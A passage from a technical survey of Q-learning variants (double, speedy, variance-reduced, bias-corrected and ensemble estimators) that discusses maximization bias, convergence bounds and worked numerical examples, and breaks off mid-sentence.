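Van Hasselt's other experiment used a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and can move in four directions to reach the goal in the upper right. Each step before the goal gives a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, an average of −1. Any action in the goal square gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. The best policy takes four steps to the goal and one action there, for an average reward of 0.2 per step. With γ = 0.95, the starting square has a value of about 0.36.

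The noise in this task is large compared with what the agent has to learn. Each reward on the way has a standard deviation of 11. Even if the agent spread 10,000 steps evenly over the 36 state-action pairs, the average reward for each pair would still have a standard deviation of about 0.66.

Van Hasselt ran each method 10,000 times, for 10,000 steps per run, with both linear and polynomial learning rates. Double Q-learning earned much more reward per step than Q-learning, but its highest estimate for the starting square was hardly closer to 0.36 than Q-learning's. In preliminary tests with higher discount factors, Q-learning did even worse, while double Q-learning was almost unaffected.

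These results are compatible because a greedy policy depends only on the order of the estimates within each state. In a square next to the goal, stepping into the goal is worth −1 + 0.95 × 5 = 3.75, and stepping back is worth 1.43. An agent that underestimates both values by 3 still steps into the goal. If it instead overestimates the value of stepping back by 3 and gets the other value right, it steps back, although its average error is half as large.

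Double Q-learning probably ranked the moves better because of where the noise was. The goal square always pays 5, so the agent's estimate of its value is exact after one update. The value estimates for all other squares are noisy, and taking the maximum inflates them. Q-learning therefore overvalues wandering around compared with finishing. Double Q-learning tends to undervalue wandering, which sends the agent towards the goal.

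In roulette and in Sutton and Barto's example, the right choice also has a fixed reward, which suits a method that errs on the low side. In the boat example, however, the best choice is to sail, and the reward for sailing is random. If dock work paid 3.4, sailing would still be better, since it is worth 3.6. But with one catch from each place in each table, double Q-learning's average target for sailing is 3.24, so it tends to favour the dock. If dock work paid 4, the agent should stay, but Q-learning's average target of 4.32 would favour sailing.

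If the agent wrongly prefers the dock, its underestimate of sailing can also last, as it does after an unlucky start.

### Bounds on the speed of convergence

For ten years, the only general guarantee for double Q-learning was convergence in the limit. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Finite-Time Analysis for Double Q-learning*, gave the first bounds after a finite number of updates. With synchronous updating and the rate 1/t^w, they showed that the error is below ε with high probability after a number of rounds on the order of

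$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\right)^{1/w}+\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-w)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof follows the same plan as van Hasselt's but puts numbers on it. They divide time into ever longer blocks and show that the difference between the tables stays below a ceiling that drops from block to block. Given that, they show the same for the distance between table A and Q\*, treating the difference between the tables as extra noise.

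Even-Dar and Mansour's bound for Q-learning has the same form, with a fourth power in place of the sixth. For double Q-learning, the best exponent for long horizons is w = 6/7, which makes the number of rounds grow with the seventh power of the effective horizon. For Q-learning, w = 0.8 gives the fifth power. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to double Q-learning's more cautious updates. They also note that both bounds depend on ε in the same way when the agent needs high accuracy.

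Zhao, Xiong and Liang (2021), in *Faster Non-asymptotic Convergence for Double Q-learning*, studied a constant learning rate α. Their bound on the error after t rounds is

$$\Big(1-\frac{(1-\gamma)\alpha}{2}\Big)^{t}\times(\text{starting error})+\frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\alpha},$$

where c includes a logarithmic factor. The first term is the remainder of the starting error. The 2 in it reflects the fact that each table gets only half of the updates. The second term is the noise that a constant rate never averages out. To bring it below ε, α has to be of the order of (1−γ)⁶ε², and the starting error then takes about 1/((1−γ)⁷ε²) rounds to fade.

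Li and colleagues proved that the corresponding power for Q-learning is four. At γ = 0.99, the guarantee for double Q-learning is worse by a factor of a million. This gap may be due more to the proof than to the algorithm. The proof by Zhao and colleagues also treats deterministic and random rewards alike, so it can't show an advantage that exists only when rewards are noisy. Zhao and colleagues suggest taking the variance of the rewards into account.

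Na and Lee (2024), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Simultaneous Double Q-learning*, changed the algorithm to make it faster and easier to analyse. Their agent updates both tables after every step. To update table A, it picks the next action with table B and values it with table A, which reverses the roles the tables have in the original algorithm. The new version learned faster than the original in three standard test tasks, with results averaged over 30 runs.

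Both tables now learn from the same outcomes, so their errors aren't independent and Lemma 1 no longer applies. If the tables start out identical, they stay identical, and the method is the same as Q-learning. Na and Lee avoid this by starting them at different random values, but the difference fades. For an action that ends the episode, the difference halves every 69 updates at their learning rate of 0.01. In Sutton and Barto's example, the method overestimated at first and then performed about as well as double Q-learning.

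Na and Lee also bound the average error, whereas earlier work gave bounds that hold with high probability. Their bound is very loose. With the learning rate and discount factor used in their experiments, it is more than a trillion, even though no estimate can exceed 100 under its assumptions.

### Twice the learning rate, and an average

Weng and colleagues calculated the exact mean squared error that remains after many updates, rather than comparing upper bounds. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of updates, so they compared the constants that multiply 1/n.

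If Q-learning uses the learning rate g/n and double Q-learning uses 2g/n, the average of double Q-learning's two tables has the same constant as Q-learning. Either table alone is at best equally good. The result requires that there is only one optimal policy, both algorithms converge and g is large enough.

The reason is fairly simple. Late in learning, the best action in each state no longer changes, so the agent always uses the same next action and the maximum plays no part. Let M be the average of the two tables. An update at rate 2α to one table moves M at rate α. Since the coin picks each table half the time, M moves on average by

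$$\alpha\big[r+\gamma M(s',\pi^*(s'))-M(s,a)\big],$$

where π\*(s′) is the optimal action in s′. This is Q-learning's own update. Doubling the rate makes up for the halved number of updates, and averaging removes the additional noise that the larger steps cause.

Double Q-learning used in this way therefore has the same long-run accuracy as ordinary Q-learning. The theorem doesn't cover exact ties or the early stage, when chance still determines which action has the highest estimate.

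Weng and colleagues' simulations cover the early stage. At equal learning rates, double Q-learning started much more slowly than Q-learning. With the doubled rate and averaging, it was usually faster. In Cart Pole, with the continuous state divided into 72 cells, they counted the episodes until the agent had a policy that kept the pole up for an average of more than 195 time steps:

| Method | Mean number of episodes |
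|---|---|
| Q-learning | 645.0 |
| Double Q-learning, doubled rate, one table | 518.0 |
| Double Q-learning, doubled rate, averaged tables | 487.5 |

In their variant of Sutton and Barto's example, doubling the learning rate and averaging the two estimates also led to a smaller share of wrong choices than plain double Q-learning. A comparison at equal learning rates, such as Na and Lee's, may therefore understate what the original algorithm can do.

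### Stuck on a value that is too low

Underestimation can perpetuate itself, as Ren and colleagues showed with a deterministic two-state problem. In state 0, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 or move to state 1 for a reward of 1. State 1 has two actions, and both give a reward of 1 and keep the agent there. At γ = 0.99, state 1 is worth 100 and state 0 is worth 110, so the agent should stay in state 0.

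The noise in this problem comes from learning, as with a neural network that never fits its targets exactly. Every new estimate has an independent error drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and these errors don't shrink over time. Ren and colleagues simplify double Q-learning by giving both sets of estimates the same target, then look for values that stay the same on average from one update to the next.

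Let y be the amount by which the agent values state 0 above 100. Before the new errors, staying then looks better than leaving by d = 0.1 + 0.99y. If p(d) is the probability that staying still looks better once the errors are added, the value stays the same on average when

$$y=p(d)\,d.$$

This equation has three solutions:

| Value of state 0 | Probability of staying | What happens nearby |
|---|---|---|
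| 100.162 | 62.2% | The value drifts back |
| 101.159 | 92.9% | The value drifts away, up or down |
| 110 | 100% | The value drifts back |

At 110, the gap of 10 between the actions is far larger than the errors, so the agent always chooses correctly. At 100.162, the gap is only 0.26 and the agent often chooses wrongly. Its value for state 0 is then exactly right for a policy that leaves with a probability of 37.8% at each step. Because the agent is likely to leave soon, staying looks barely worthwhile, which in turn keeps the agent likely to leave.

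Ren and colleagues simulated the problem 1,000 times with normally distributed errors and a learning rate of 0.01. Lucky errors can carry the agent past the middle solution, but after 200,000 updates, nearly a third of the runs had still not found the optimal solution.

This is consistent with van Hasselt's convergence theorem, which applies to tables whose noise shrinks to zero. The two lower solutions disappear when the errors are small enough (below about 0.65 in size for uniform errors), leaving only the correct one.

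Q-learning does no better in this problem. With the same errors, it overestimates the value of state 1 as 133.3, because the higher of two errors averages 1/3 and the loop multiplies that by 100. Its only solution values state 0 at about 133.5, and there it chooses to stay only about 60% of the time. Double Q-learning can get stuck at a similar policy, but it can also reach a good solution.

Ren and colleagues leave open whether Q-learning can have several solutions in general, but in their model it has only one. As long as the errors don't depend on the estimates, changing the values in the table by at most some amount changes the average of the noisy maximum by at most γ times that amount, so the argument that gives the Bellman equation a single solution applies here too.

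The proposed remedy is to set a lower bound on the target. The agent groups similar states together, builds a simple model from its past experience, and solves that model for a cautious estimate of each state's value. It then uses the higher of this estimate and the usual target. In the two-state problem, a lower bound of 100.5 for state 0 was enough to get the agent unstuck. A bound of 100 also seemed to work, because cutting off the low errors raises the average.

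In tests on Atari games, the floor sped up learning and raised final scores in most cases. An agent that relied on the simple model alone didn't beat the standard methods. Atari games are nearly deterministic, so past results are a safer guide there than in a stochastic environment, where a few lucky outcomes could set the floor too high. Taking the higher value would then bring overestimation back. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this risk and use a conservative method to solve the model.

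### Does it need fewer samples?

Overestimation makes Q-learning need more samples in the worst case, but Li and colleagues found it unclear whether double Q-learning provably needs fewer. The question still appears to be open in late 2026. Chen and colleagues' November 2026 monograph on the theory analyses Q-learning at length but has no section on double Q-learning.

The two actions in the problem that Li and colleagues constructed are identical, so the double estimator has no bias. Double Q-learning may well avoid the extra factor of the effective horizon in that problem for this reason.

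A proof for all problems would also have to cover near ties. When the gap between two actions' values is about as large as the noise in their estimates, the double estimator's bias reaches 0.24 standard deviations. This is smaller than the single estimator's worst bias of 0.40, but of the same order. The double estimator's bias also never changes sign, so in a loop it would accumulate as overestimation does. A problem with a suitable gap might therefore be about as hard for double Q-learning as Li and colleagues' problem is for Q-learning, though this argument is only heuristic.

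Experimental comparisons of double Q-learning and Q-learning are also inconclusive, according to Zhao and colleagues, partly because the result depends on whether double Q-learning uses the same learning rate as Q-learning or twice that rate.

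## Speedy Q-learning: faster correction of old estimates

Double Q-learning keeps lucky outcomes from inflating new targets, but each table still averages its new targets with all the old ones. *Speedy Q-Learning* (Azar, Munos and colleagues, 2011) deals with the old targets. Its agent keeps a copy of its table from one round earlier, uses it to calculate how much each target has changed since then, and corrects its estimate for that change almost at once.

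### Two learning rates in one update

The basic version uses synchronous updating. In round k, counting from 0, the agent draws a reward r and a next state s′ for every state-action pair. For any table Q, let

$$\hat T_kQ(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)$$

be the target that this sample gives with the values in that table. Ordinary Q-learning with the learning rate 1/(k+1) moves Q_k towards the target from Q_k. Adding and subtracting the target from the previous table, Q_{k−1}, splits this step in two without changing it:

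$$Q_{k+1}=Q_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\big(\hat T_kQ_{k-1}-Q_k\big)+\frac{1}{k+1}\big(\hat T_kQ_k-\hat T_kQ_{k-1}\big).$$

Speedy Q-learning changes only the last coefficient:

$$Q_{k+1}=Q_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\big(\hat T_kQ_{k-1}-Q_k\big)+\frac{k}{k+1}\big(\hat T_kQ_k-\hat T_kQ_{k-1}\big).$$

In round 0, the previous table is simply a copy of the starting table.

The gap between the old target and the estimate contains all the randomness of the latest sample, so its rate has to shrink. The two targets use the same reward and next state, so subtracting one from the other cancels the reward and leaves γ times the amount by which the highest estimate in s′ changed in the previous round. As Azar and colleagues point out, this difference goes to zero as the estimates approach Q\*, so its rate doesn't have to shrink. No estimate moves by more than the order of 1/k in round k, so the difference adds little noise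 even at nearly full weight. If the agent drew separate next states for the two targets, their difference would stay noisy and the estimates would never settle.

Suppose there are no storms in the boat example, so that sailing is worth 4.5. The highest estimate at the fishing ground is 10 in the first ten rounds and 5 in every later round. After ten rounds, both methods' estimates for sailing are 9. One round later, Q-learning's estimate is 8.6 and speedy Q-learning's is 4.9. After a hundred rounds, the estimates are 4.95 and 4.545. Q-learning's average still includes all ten old targets at full weight, while in speedy Q-learning's estimate the ten together have the weight of one.

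### What is left of a wrong starting value

In the world without rewards, where one action leads back to the same state and pays nothing, the error after k rounds of speedy Q-learning is

$$Q_k=\frac{\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^k}{k}\,Q_0=\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma^k)}{(1-\gamma)k}\,Q_0 .$$

For large k, the part of the starting value Q_0 that remains after k rounds of speedy Q-learning is about γQ_0/((1−γ)k). At γ = 0.9, about 0.9% of the starting value remains after 1,000 rounds, compared with 47% for Q-learning at the linear rate.

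Q-learning with the rescaled linear rate removes the starting error almost as well, but its estimates are noisier. The last column below gives the standard deviation of the estimate for deep water. Fishing ends the day, so the two targets are equal and speedy Q-learning reduces to the plain average of the catches.

| Method, at γ = 0.9 | Starting error left after 1,000 updates | After 10,000 updates | Standard deviation after 10,000 catches |
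|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 1/t | 47% | 37% | 0.05 |
| Q-learning, 1/(1+0.1t) | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.11 |
| Speedy Q-learning | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.05 |

The reason becomes clearer in a shorter form of the update:

$$Q_{k+1}=\frac{k\,Q_k+D_k}{k+1},\qquad D_k=k\,\hat T_kQ_k-(k-1)\,\hat T_kQ_{k-1}.$$

The estimate is thus the plain average of D_0, D_1, …, D_k. If each state has only one action, D_k for a state equals the sampled reward plus γ times D_{k−1} for the next state. Applying this rule back to round 0 shows that D_k is the discounted sum of rewards along a simulated path of k+1 steps, plus γ^(k+1) times the starting value of the state where the path ends. Speedy Q-learning therefore averages sampled returns that depend less and less on the starting values, whereas Q-learning averages targets that contain its own earlier estimates. The paths in successive rounds overlap, so the returns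 aren't independent, and their noise averages out more slowly than that of separate episodes.

### The theorem and its proof

Azar and colleagues assume that no reward is larger in size than R_max. With probability at least 1−δ, they show, the largest error in the table after T rounds is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\frac{\gamma}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2SA/\delta)}{T}}\right).$$

The γ/T term covers the starting error, and the square root covers the noise.

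The proof must first show that the estimates stay bounded, since they could otherwise grow without limit because D_k multiplies whole tables by k. Let V_max be R_max/(1−γ), the largest value any policy can have. The update gives (k+1)Q_{k+1} = kQ_k + D_k. Adding D_k to a table can't change a state's maximum by more than the largest entry of D_k in size. So if no entry of D_k exceeds V_max in size, no entry of D_{k+1} exceeds R_max + γV_max, which equals V_max. The estimates are averages of these entries, so they can't exceed V_max in size either.

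The central step is an identity. Let TQ be the exact right-hand side of the Bellman equation for a table Q, averaged over all next states. Given the earlier rounds, D_k averages kTQ_k − (k−1)TQ_{k−1}. Let ε_k be the difference between that average and the sampled D_k, and let E_k be the sum of these sampling errors up to round k. When one adds up the rounds, the intermediate Bellman terms cancel in pairs, which leaves

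$$Q_{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}\,TQ_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\,TQ_0-\frac{E_k}{k+1}.$$

Each new table is therefore almost a full Bellman backup of the one before. For Q-learning with the same learning rate, the corresponding formula is

$$Q_{k+1}=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=0}^{k}\big(TQ_j-\varepsilon_j\big),$$

where ε_j is again that round's sampling error. In a longer journal version, Azar and colleagues trace Q-learning's slow convergence to this average over all past backups. Both methods average the noise, but only Q-learning also averages the progress.

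Since a Bellman backup shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, the identity limits how errors build up. If e_k is the largest error after k rounds, then

$$(k+1)\,e_{k+1}\le\gamma\,k\,e_k+\gamma\,e_0+|E_k|,$$

where |E_k| is the largest entry of E_k in size. Repeating this inequality shows that k·e_k is never more than 1/(1−γ) times the sum of γe_0 and the largest |E_j| so far.

It remains to limit the accumulated noise. Whatever happened earlier, the next sampling error averages zero, so E_k is a martingale, like a gambler's running total in a fair game. No single sampling error exceeds 2V_max. For such a total, the maximal Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives a probability of at most exp(−x²/(8TV_max²)) that it rises above x at any time in T rounds. Azar and colleagues apply this in both directions to all SA state-action pairs. With probability at least 1−δ, no total ever exceeds

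$$V_{\max}\sqrt{8T\ln(2SA/\delta)}$$

in size. Dividing by T and multiplying by the effective horizon gives the noise term of the theorem.

The number of rounds needed to reduce the error to ε is therefore on the order of ln(SA/δ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²). For rewards between 0 and 1, the journal version gives a constant of 4. With 100 state-action pairs, γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives about 30 million rounds. The world without rewards needs only about 90 rounds to reduce a starting error of 1 to 0.1, so the guarantee mostly reflects worst-case noise.

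### Samples, computation and memory

Azar and colleagues compared their method with three others. Model-based value iteration estimates the transition probabilities and solves the estimated model. Phased Q-learning collects a batch of samples for every state-action pair before each update. The table gives the guarantees known at the time, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Samples | Computation | Memory |
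|---|---|---|---|
| Speedy Q-learning | SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | SA |
| Q-learning, best polynomial rate | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε^2.5) | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε^2.5) | SA |
| Model-based value iteration | SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | The smaller of SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) and SA(S+1) |
| Phased Q-learning | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | SA |

Speedy Q-learning stores two tables of action values instead of one, a factor of two that the comparison table leaves out. Its advantage over model-based value iteration was that it used less computation and memory, since the model-based method has to sweep repeatedly through the estimated model.

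The journal version adds an algorithm for an agent that visits one state at a time. Each round of learning ends only when the agent has tried every action in every state at least once. If L is the expected number of steps this takes, the algorithm's bound grows in proportion to L, while the corresponding bound for Q-learning grows as about L^4.34 with the best polynomial learning rate.

This version still depends on exploration. Within a round, all targets use the tables from the two previous rounds. If the agent stops choosing dock work after an unlucky start, the round never ends, and the agent keeps using the same old tables to compute targets for every other action. The proof assumes an exploration policy under which this can't happen.

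### Experiments on three problems

The journal version tests the synchronous algorithm on three problems with about 2,500 states each:

- In a chain with a reward of 1 per step at either end and −1 elsewhere, each action jumps a random distance in the chosen direction.
- In a combination lock, the right action advances one position at a small cost, and the wrong one throws the lock back to a random earlier position. Only the last position pays.
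- On a grid, the agent has to avoid penalty squares at the edges and in the centre, and moves as intended with probability 0.6.

Azar and colleagues allowed each algorithm 100,000 samples per state-action pair and 30 seconds of computing time, or 60 seconds on the grid. They chose starting values at random between −1/(1−γ) and 1/(1−γ). They scored each algorithm by the largest absolute error in its table, averaged over 50 runs.

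With an effective horizon of 1,000, speedy Q-learning's final error was about 30 times smaller than that of Q-learning, the next best method, on all three problems. It was about a hundred times smaller than that of model-based value iteration, which probably had too little time to solve its model. With horizons of ten or less, value iteration was slightly better.

The comparison with Q-learning depends heavily on the learning rates, which were 1/t^w with w equal to 0.51, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. All three problems have states that are impossible to leave and give the same reward forever, so the error in a starting value shrinks there just as it does in the world without rewards. At γ = 0.999, 99% of that error remains after 100,000 updates under the linear rate, and 56% remains under w = 0.51, the fastest schedule tested. Speedy Q-learning leaves 1%. This difference alone would produce a gap of roughly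 the size observed. The rescaled linear rate would also leave 1%, but it wasn't tested. The experiments therefore show that speedy Q-learning removes large starting errors quickly, but they are weaker evidence on whether it beats a well-tuned Q-learning agent.

### Maximization bias remains, but old bias fades

Speedy Q-learning uses the same table to choose the best next action and to estimate its value. After one catch in each place, the highest estimate at the fishing ground therefore still averages 7 instead of 5. The almost full backup also passes a new lucky estimate on to earlier actions as quickly as it later passes on the correction. It treats underestimates the same way, so errors in both directions last for less time.

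Van Hasselt's roulette table shows how much this can help. Every bet leads back to the same state. If all estimates start at 0, the speedy estimate for a bet is its average winnings per spin plus almost γ times the previous round's highest estimate. With γ = 0.95, the highest estimate therefore settles near 20 times the luckiest bet's average winnings, or at 0 if even that bet has lost money and walking away looks best. If all bets share one wheel with 38 numbers, a rough calculation gives these typical values:

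| Rounds | Average winnings of the luckiest bet | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37 cents per spin | About 7 dollars |
| 10,000 | 7.5 cents per spin | About 1.50 dollars |
| 100,000 | −1.3 cents per spin | 0, for walking away |

After 10,000 rounds, the agent would still bet, entirely because the loop multiplies maximization bias. After 100,000 rounds, it would walk away in more than nine runs out of ten. At that point, Q-learning's estimates were still over 22 dollars with the linear rate, and a similar calculation puts them at around 4 dollars with the rescaled linear rate. The rescaled rate reduces the weight of old targets just as fast, but it averages each bet's winnings over effectively fewer spins, so the luckiest bet stands out more.

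The same difference may matter in the four-state problem on which Li and colleagues proved Q-learning slow. With two identical actions, Q-learning's error there is of the order of 1/((1−γ)²√T). Under speedy Q-learning, the noise in each action's estimate is only of the order of 1/√((1−γ)T), and the loop multiplies it by the effective horizon, giving a total of the order of 1/((1−γ)^1.5 √T). This would reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of the effective horizon. The estimate is heuristic, and the proof by Azar and colleagues can't establish such a reduction, because it allows every sampling error to be as large as 2V_max, far above its typical size in that problem.

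No published experiment seems to have tested any of this directly. Azar and colleagues report absolute errors, which don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

### Better rates and less noise

Later work removed much of speedy Q-learning's apparent advantage over ordinary Q-learning. The 2021 bound by Li and colleagues for ordinary Q-learning with constant and rescaled linear learning rates matches the guarantee for speedy Q-learning, which needs twice the computation and storage.

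Wainwright (2019), in *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal*, went further by reducing the noise in the targets. The algorithm works in stages. At the start of each stage, the agent stores its current table as a reference table Q̄. It then draws N samples for every state-action pair and averages the resulting targets to estimate TQ̄, the exact backup of the reference table. During the rest of the stage, it uses the target

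$$\hat T_kQ_k-\hat T_k\bar Q+\tilde T_N\bar Q,$$

where T̃_N Q̄ is that average. As in speedy Q-learning, the agent applies the same new sample to two tables, so most of the luck cancels.

Suppose the highest estimate at the fishing ground is 5.2 in the reference table and 5.0 in the current one. Because of storms, an ordinary target for sailing is 4.5 or 0, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The difference between the two tables' targets is −0.18 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The averaged backup of the reference table adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.06 if N is 1,000. This error stays the same until the stage ends, so more updates before then can't remove it.

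Each stage halves the error bound with about 1/(1−γ)³ updates at the rescaled linear rate, and N quadruples from one stage to the next. Wainwright shows that the method needs on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples in total, up to logarithmic factors. In the proof, a first run reduces the error to about R_max/√(1−γ), which makes the targets accurate enough for a sharper bound on the remaining stages. In a simulation, the method performed about as well as ordinary Q-learning at γ = 0.5 and clearly better at γ = 0.85.

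Variance reduction limits maximization bias by making the estimates less noisy. It doesn't separate choosing an action from estimating its value either, and it requires a simulator or another way to draw many samples of every action at the start of each stage.

Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, show that estimating a model and solving it needs on the order of SA ln(SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) samples to find a policy within ε of the best, for any meaningful ε. They prove that no method with a fixed sampling plan can find such a policy with fewer samples, up to a constant factor. They also found gaps in the proof of an influential 2013 lower bound, which was for estimating Q\* rather than finding a good policy.

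Such results describe how sample requirements grow and can mislead about particular cases. The constant in Zurek and Chen's guarantee is 37², or 1,369. In the earlier example with 100 state-action pairs, their guarantee requires fewer samples than the one for speedy Q-learning only when the effective horizon exceeds about 400.

### Over-relaxation, momentum and Zap Q-learning

John, Kamanchi and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Generalized Speedy Q-learning*, speed up the method further in problems where every action can leave the agent in the same state. They use over-relaxation, which *Successive Over Relaxation Q-Learning* (2019) had already applied to ordinary Q-learning. The Bellman backup becomes

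$$w\,TQ(s,a)+(1-w)\max_c Q(s,c),$$

with w above 1. This shrinks errors by a factor of 1−w(1−γ) instead of γ, and the main term of the error bound improves by a factor of w. If every action has a 90% chance of staying put and γ is 0.9, w can be as high as 5.26 and the factor falls from 0.9 to 0.47. The resulting action values can differ from Q\*, but the highest value in each state is the same, and so is the value of the greedy policy.

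John and colleagues tested their method on 100 random problems with ten states, five actions and γ = 0.6. Its average absolute error fell faster than that of speedy Q-learning, Q-learning and double Q-learning. To choose the largest safe w, the agent has to know the probability that each action will leave it in the same state. If even one action never does, as in the boat example, w can't exceed 1.

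Momentum, a related way to speed up learning, adds a fraction m of the table's last change, Q_k − Q_{k−1}, to the next update. With a constant m, this eventually acts like a learning rate 1/(1−m) times as large. Setting m to γ therefore turns the linear rate into roughly the rescaled one, with the same extra noise in estimates that don't depend on any others. Speedy Q-learning avoids this noise because it uses the change in the target instead, which is zero when an action ends the episode.

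*Fastest Convergence for Q-Learning* (Devraj and Meyn, 2017) replaces the single learning rate with a matrix. It starts from updates with the rate g/n and looks for the g that gives the least noise in the long run. In the world without rewards, the best g is 1/(1−γ), the value used in the rescaled linear rate. With this g, the first update removes all of the starting error, as in the Newton–Raphson method for solving equations.

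With many states, the best gain is a matrix that also describes which actions lead to which others. A disappointing catch then lowers the estimate for sailing in the same step, without waiting for the boat's next trip. The right matrix depends on the transition probabilities and on which actions currently look best, so the agent has to estimate it while learning. Devraj and Meyn's Zap Q-learning updates the matrix at a faster rate than the action values so that it can keep up with them. This achieves the lowest possible variance in the long run, but the matrix has a row and a column for every state-action pair. Like Weng and colleagues' result for double Q-learning, this result concerns long-run variance and doesn't measure early maximization bias. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) considers stability the greatest benefit of the matrix, because the method also works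 with nonlinear function approximation.

Recent theory has mostly improved plain Q-learning and model-based methods instead of extending speedy Q-learning. *Achieving ε^{-2} Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) considers tasks without discounting, where one can no longer argue that a Bellman backup shrinks errors by a factor of γ. Its agent replaces half of the sampled next states, chosen at random, with the current state. This added chance of staying put makes convergence provable, with a number of samples that grows only as 1/ε². Over-relaxation instead exploits a chance of staying put that the task already has.

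## Estimators between the single and the double

Speedy Q-learning leaves maximization bias in place, while double Q-learning can undervalue a good action. Several other methods are designed to have a bias between those of the single and double estimators. Most of them keep the usual target and change only the estimate of the best action's value in the next state.

### Subtracting an estimate of the bias

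The most direct remedy is to calculate the expected bias and subtract it. Lee and Powell (2012), in *An Intelligent Battery Controller Using Bias-Corrected Q-learning*, tried this on a simulated battery that buys and sells electricity. Prices averaged about 50 dollars per megawatt-hour but sometimes jumped above 1,000, and the discount factor was 0.99. For a state with m actions, their target is

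$$\bar r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)-\Big(k+\frac{0.577}{k}\Big)\sigma,\qquad k=\sqrt{2\ln m-\ln\ln m-\ln 4\pi}.$$

Here r̄ is the action's average reward so far, and σ is the standard deviation of the average reward for the action that currently looks best. The bracket approximates the expected maximum of m independent normal errors, in standard deviations. It gives 1.63 for ten actions (the exact value is 1.54) and 2.52 for a hundred (the exact value is 2.51). With two to four actions, the number under the root is negative, so the formula fails.

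The correction assumes that all actions have the same reward distribution. Lee and Powell acknowledge that it usually subtracts too much, but they consider this the milder error because taking the maximum propagates high estimates more readily than low ones. In the battery simulation, Q-learning's policy performed poorly for the first million samples and then took about two million more to reach the level that the corrected version reached within one million.

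Lee, Defourny and Powell (2013) developed the method further in *Bias-corrected Q-learning to control max-operator bias in Q-learning*, and Lee and Powell extended it to problems with several states in *Bias-corrected q-learning with multistate extension*. *Two-Step Q-Learning* (2024) points out that the correction has a noticeable effect only early in learning. The correction is also most useful then, because early overestimates can last a long time.

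### Mixing the two estimators

Zhang, Pan and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Weighted Double Q-Learning*, combined the single and double estimators. Suppose table A ranks a\* highest and a_L lowest in the next state. The target for table A is

$$r+\gamma\big[w\,Q_A(s',a^*)+(1-w)\,Q_B(s',a^*)\big],\qquad w=\frac{D}{c+D},$$

where D is the distance between table B's values for a\* and a_L, and c is a constant that the user sets. When the actions seem to differ widely, the agent relies more on the single estimator.

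The fishing ground example shows that c is hard to choose. Deep water gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, and each value table has one catch from each place. The table below varies the reward from near water, but the best action has an expected reward of 5 in every row.

| Near water pays | Single estimator, one table | Double estimator | Fixed weight w that removes the bias | Weighted estimate with c = 10 |
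|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.8 |

With c = 10, the estimate is too low in the first row, nearly right in the middle row and too high in the last. When both places are worth 5, w should be 0, but chance makes their values in table B differ, so the agent still gives the single estimator some weight.

Self-correcting Q-learning, from Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, compares each estimate with its previous value. The agent picks the next action with the highest value of

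$$Q_n(s',a)-\beta\big[Q_n(s',a)-Q_{n-1}(s',a)\big],\qquad \beta\ge 1,$$

and then uses Q_n for that action in the target. Suppose one lucky catch has just raised the estimate for deep water from 5 to 6, while near water remains at 4. With β = 3, deep water scores 6 − 3 × 1 = 3, so the agent picks near water and uses 4 in the target. With β = 1, it would pick deep water and use 6.

Zhu and Rigotti justify the rule with an idealised model in which the two sets of estimates are correlated in a particular way. In that model, the result is a mixture with weight 1/β on the single estimator and 1 − 1/β on the double. The ideal β would therefore be about 1.7 in the first row of the table and 5 in the second, and no finite value would be large enough in the third. They concede that successive Q-learning estimates are related in a more complicated way and that the ideal β cannot be known in practice.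 They recommend values from 2 to 4, or higher when rewards are very noisy.

### Averaging over several tables

Averaged and ensemble Q-learning, both from 2017, take the maximum over an average of N tables:

$$r+\gamma\max_b\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(s',b).$$

If the tables have independent errors of equal size, averaging four of them halves the noise and therefore the bias. But Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Maxmin Q-learning* that the bias never becomes negative. If the tables only divide up the same catches, averaging them reproduces the single estimator. Averaged Q-learning uses earlier versions of one table, whose errors overlap, so it is most useful when training itself adds noise, as it does with neural networks.

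Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, describe ensemble bootstrapped Q-learning, a 2021 method, as an extension of double Q-learning to more tables. One table j, picked at random, selects the action a\*, and all the others value it:

$$r+\gamma\,\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\ne j}Q_i(s',a^*).$$

With a fixed amount of data, using more tables makes the choice worse but the valuation less noisy. In the earlier example with two options worth 1 and 0, the double estimator had a bias of −0.24 and a mean squared error of 1.24. Dividing the same data among ten tables gives a bias of −0.38 and a mean squared error of 0.93, which is still more than twice the single estimator's 0.42.

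Schmitt-Förster and Sutter (2024), in *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging*, average N tables and then assume that the true values could be somewhat worse. For estimates stored in a table, their target simplifies to

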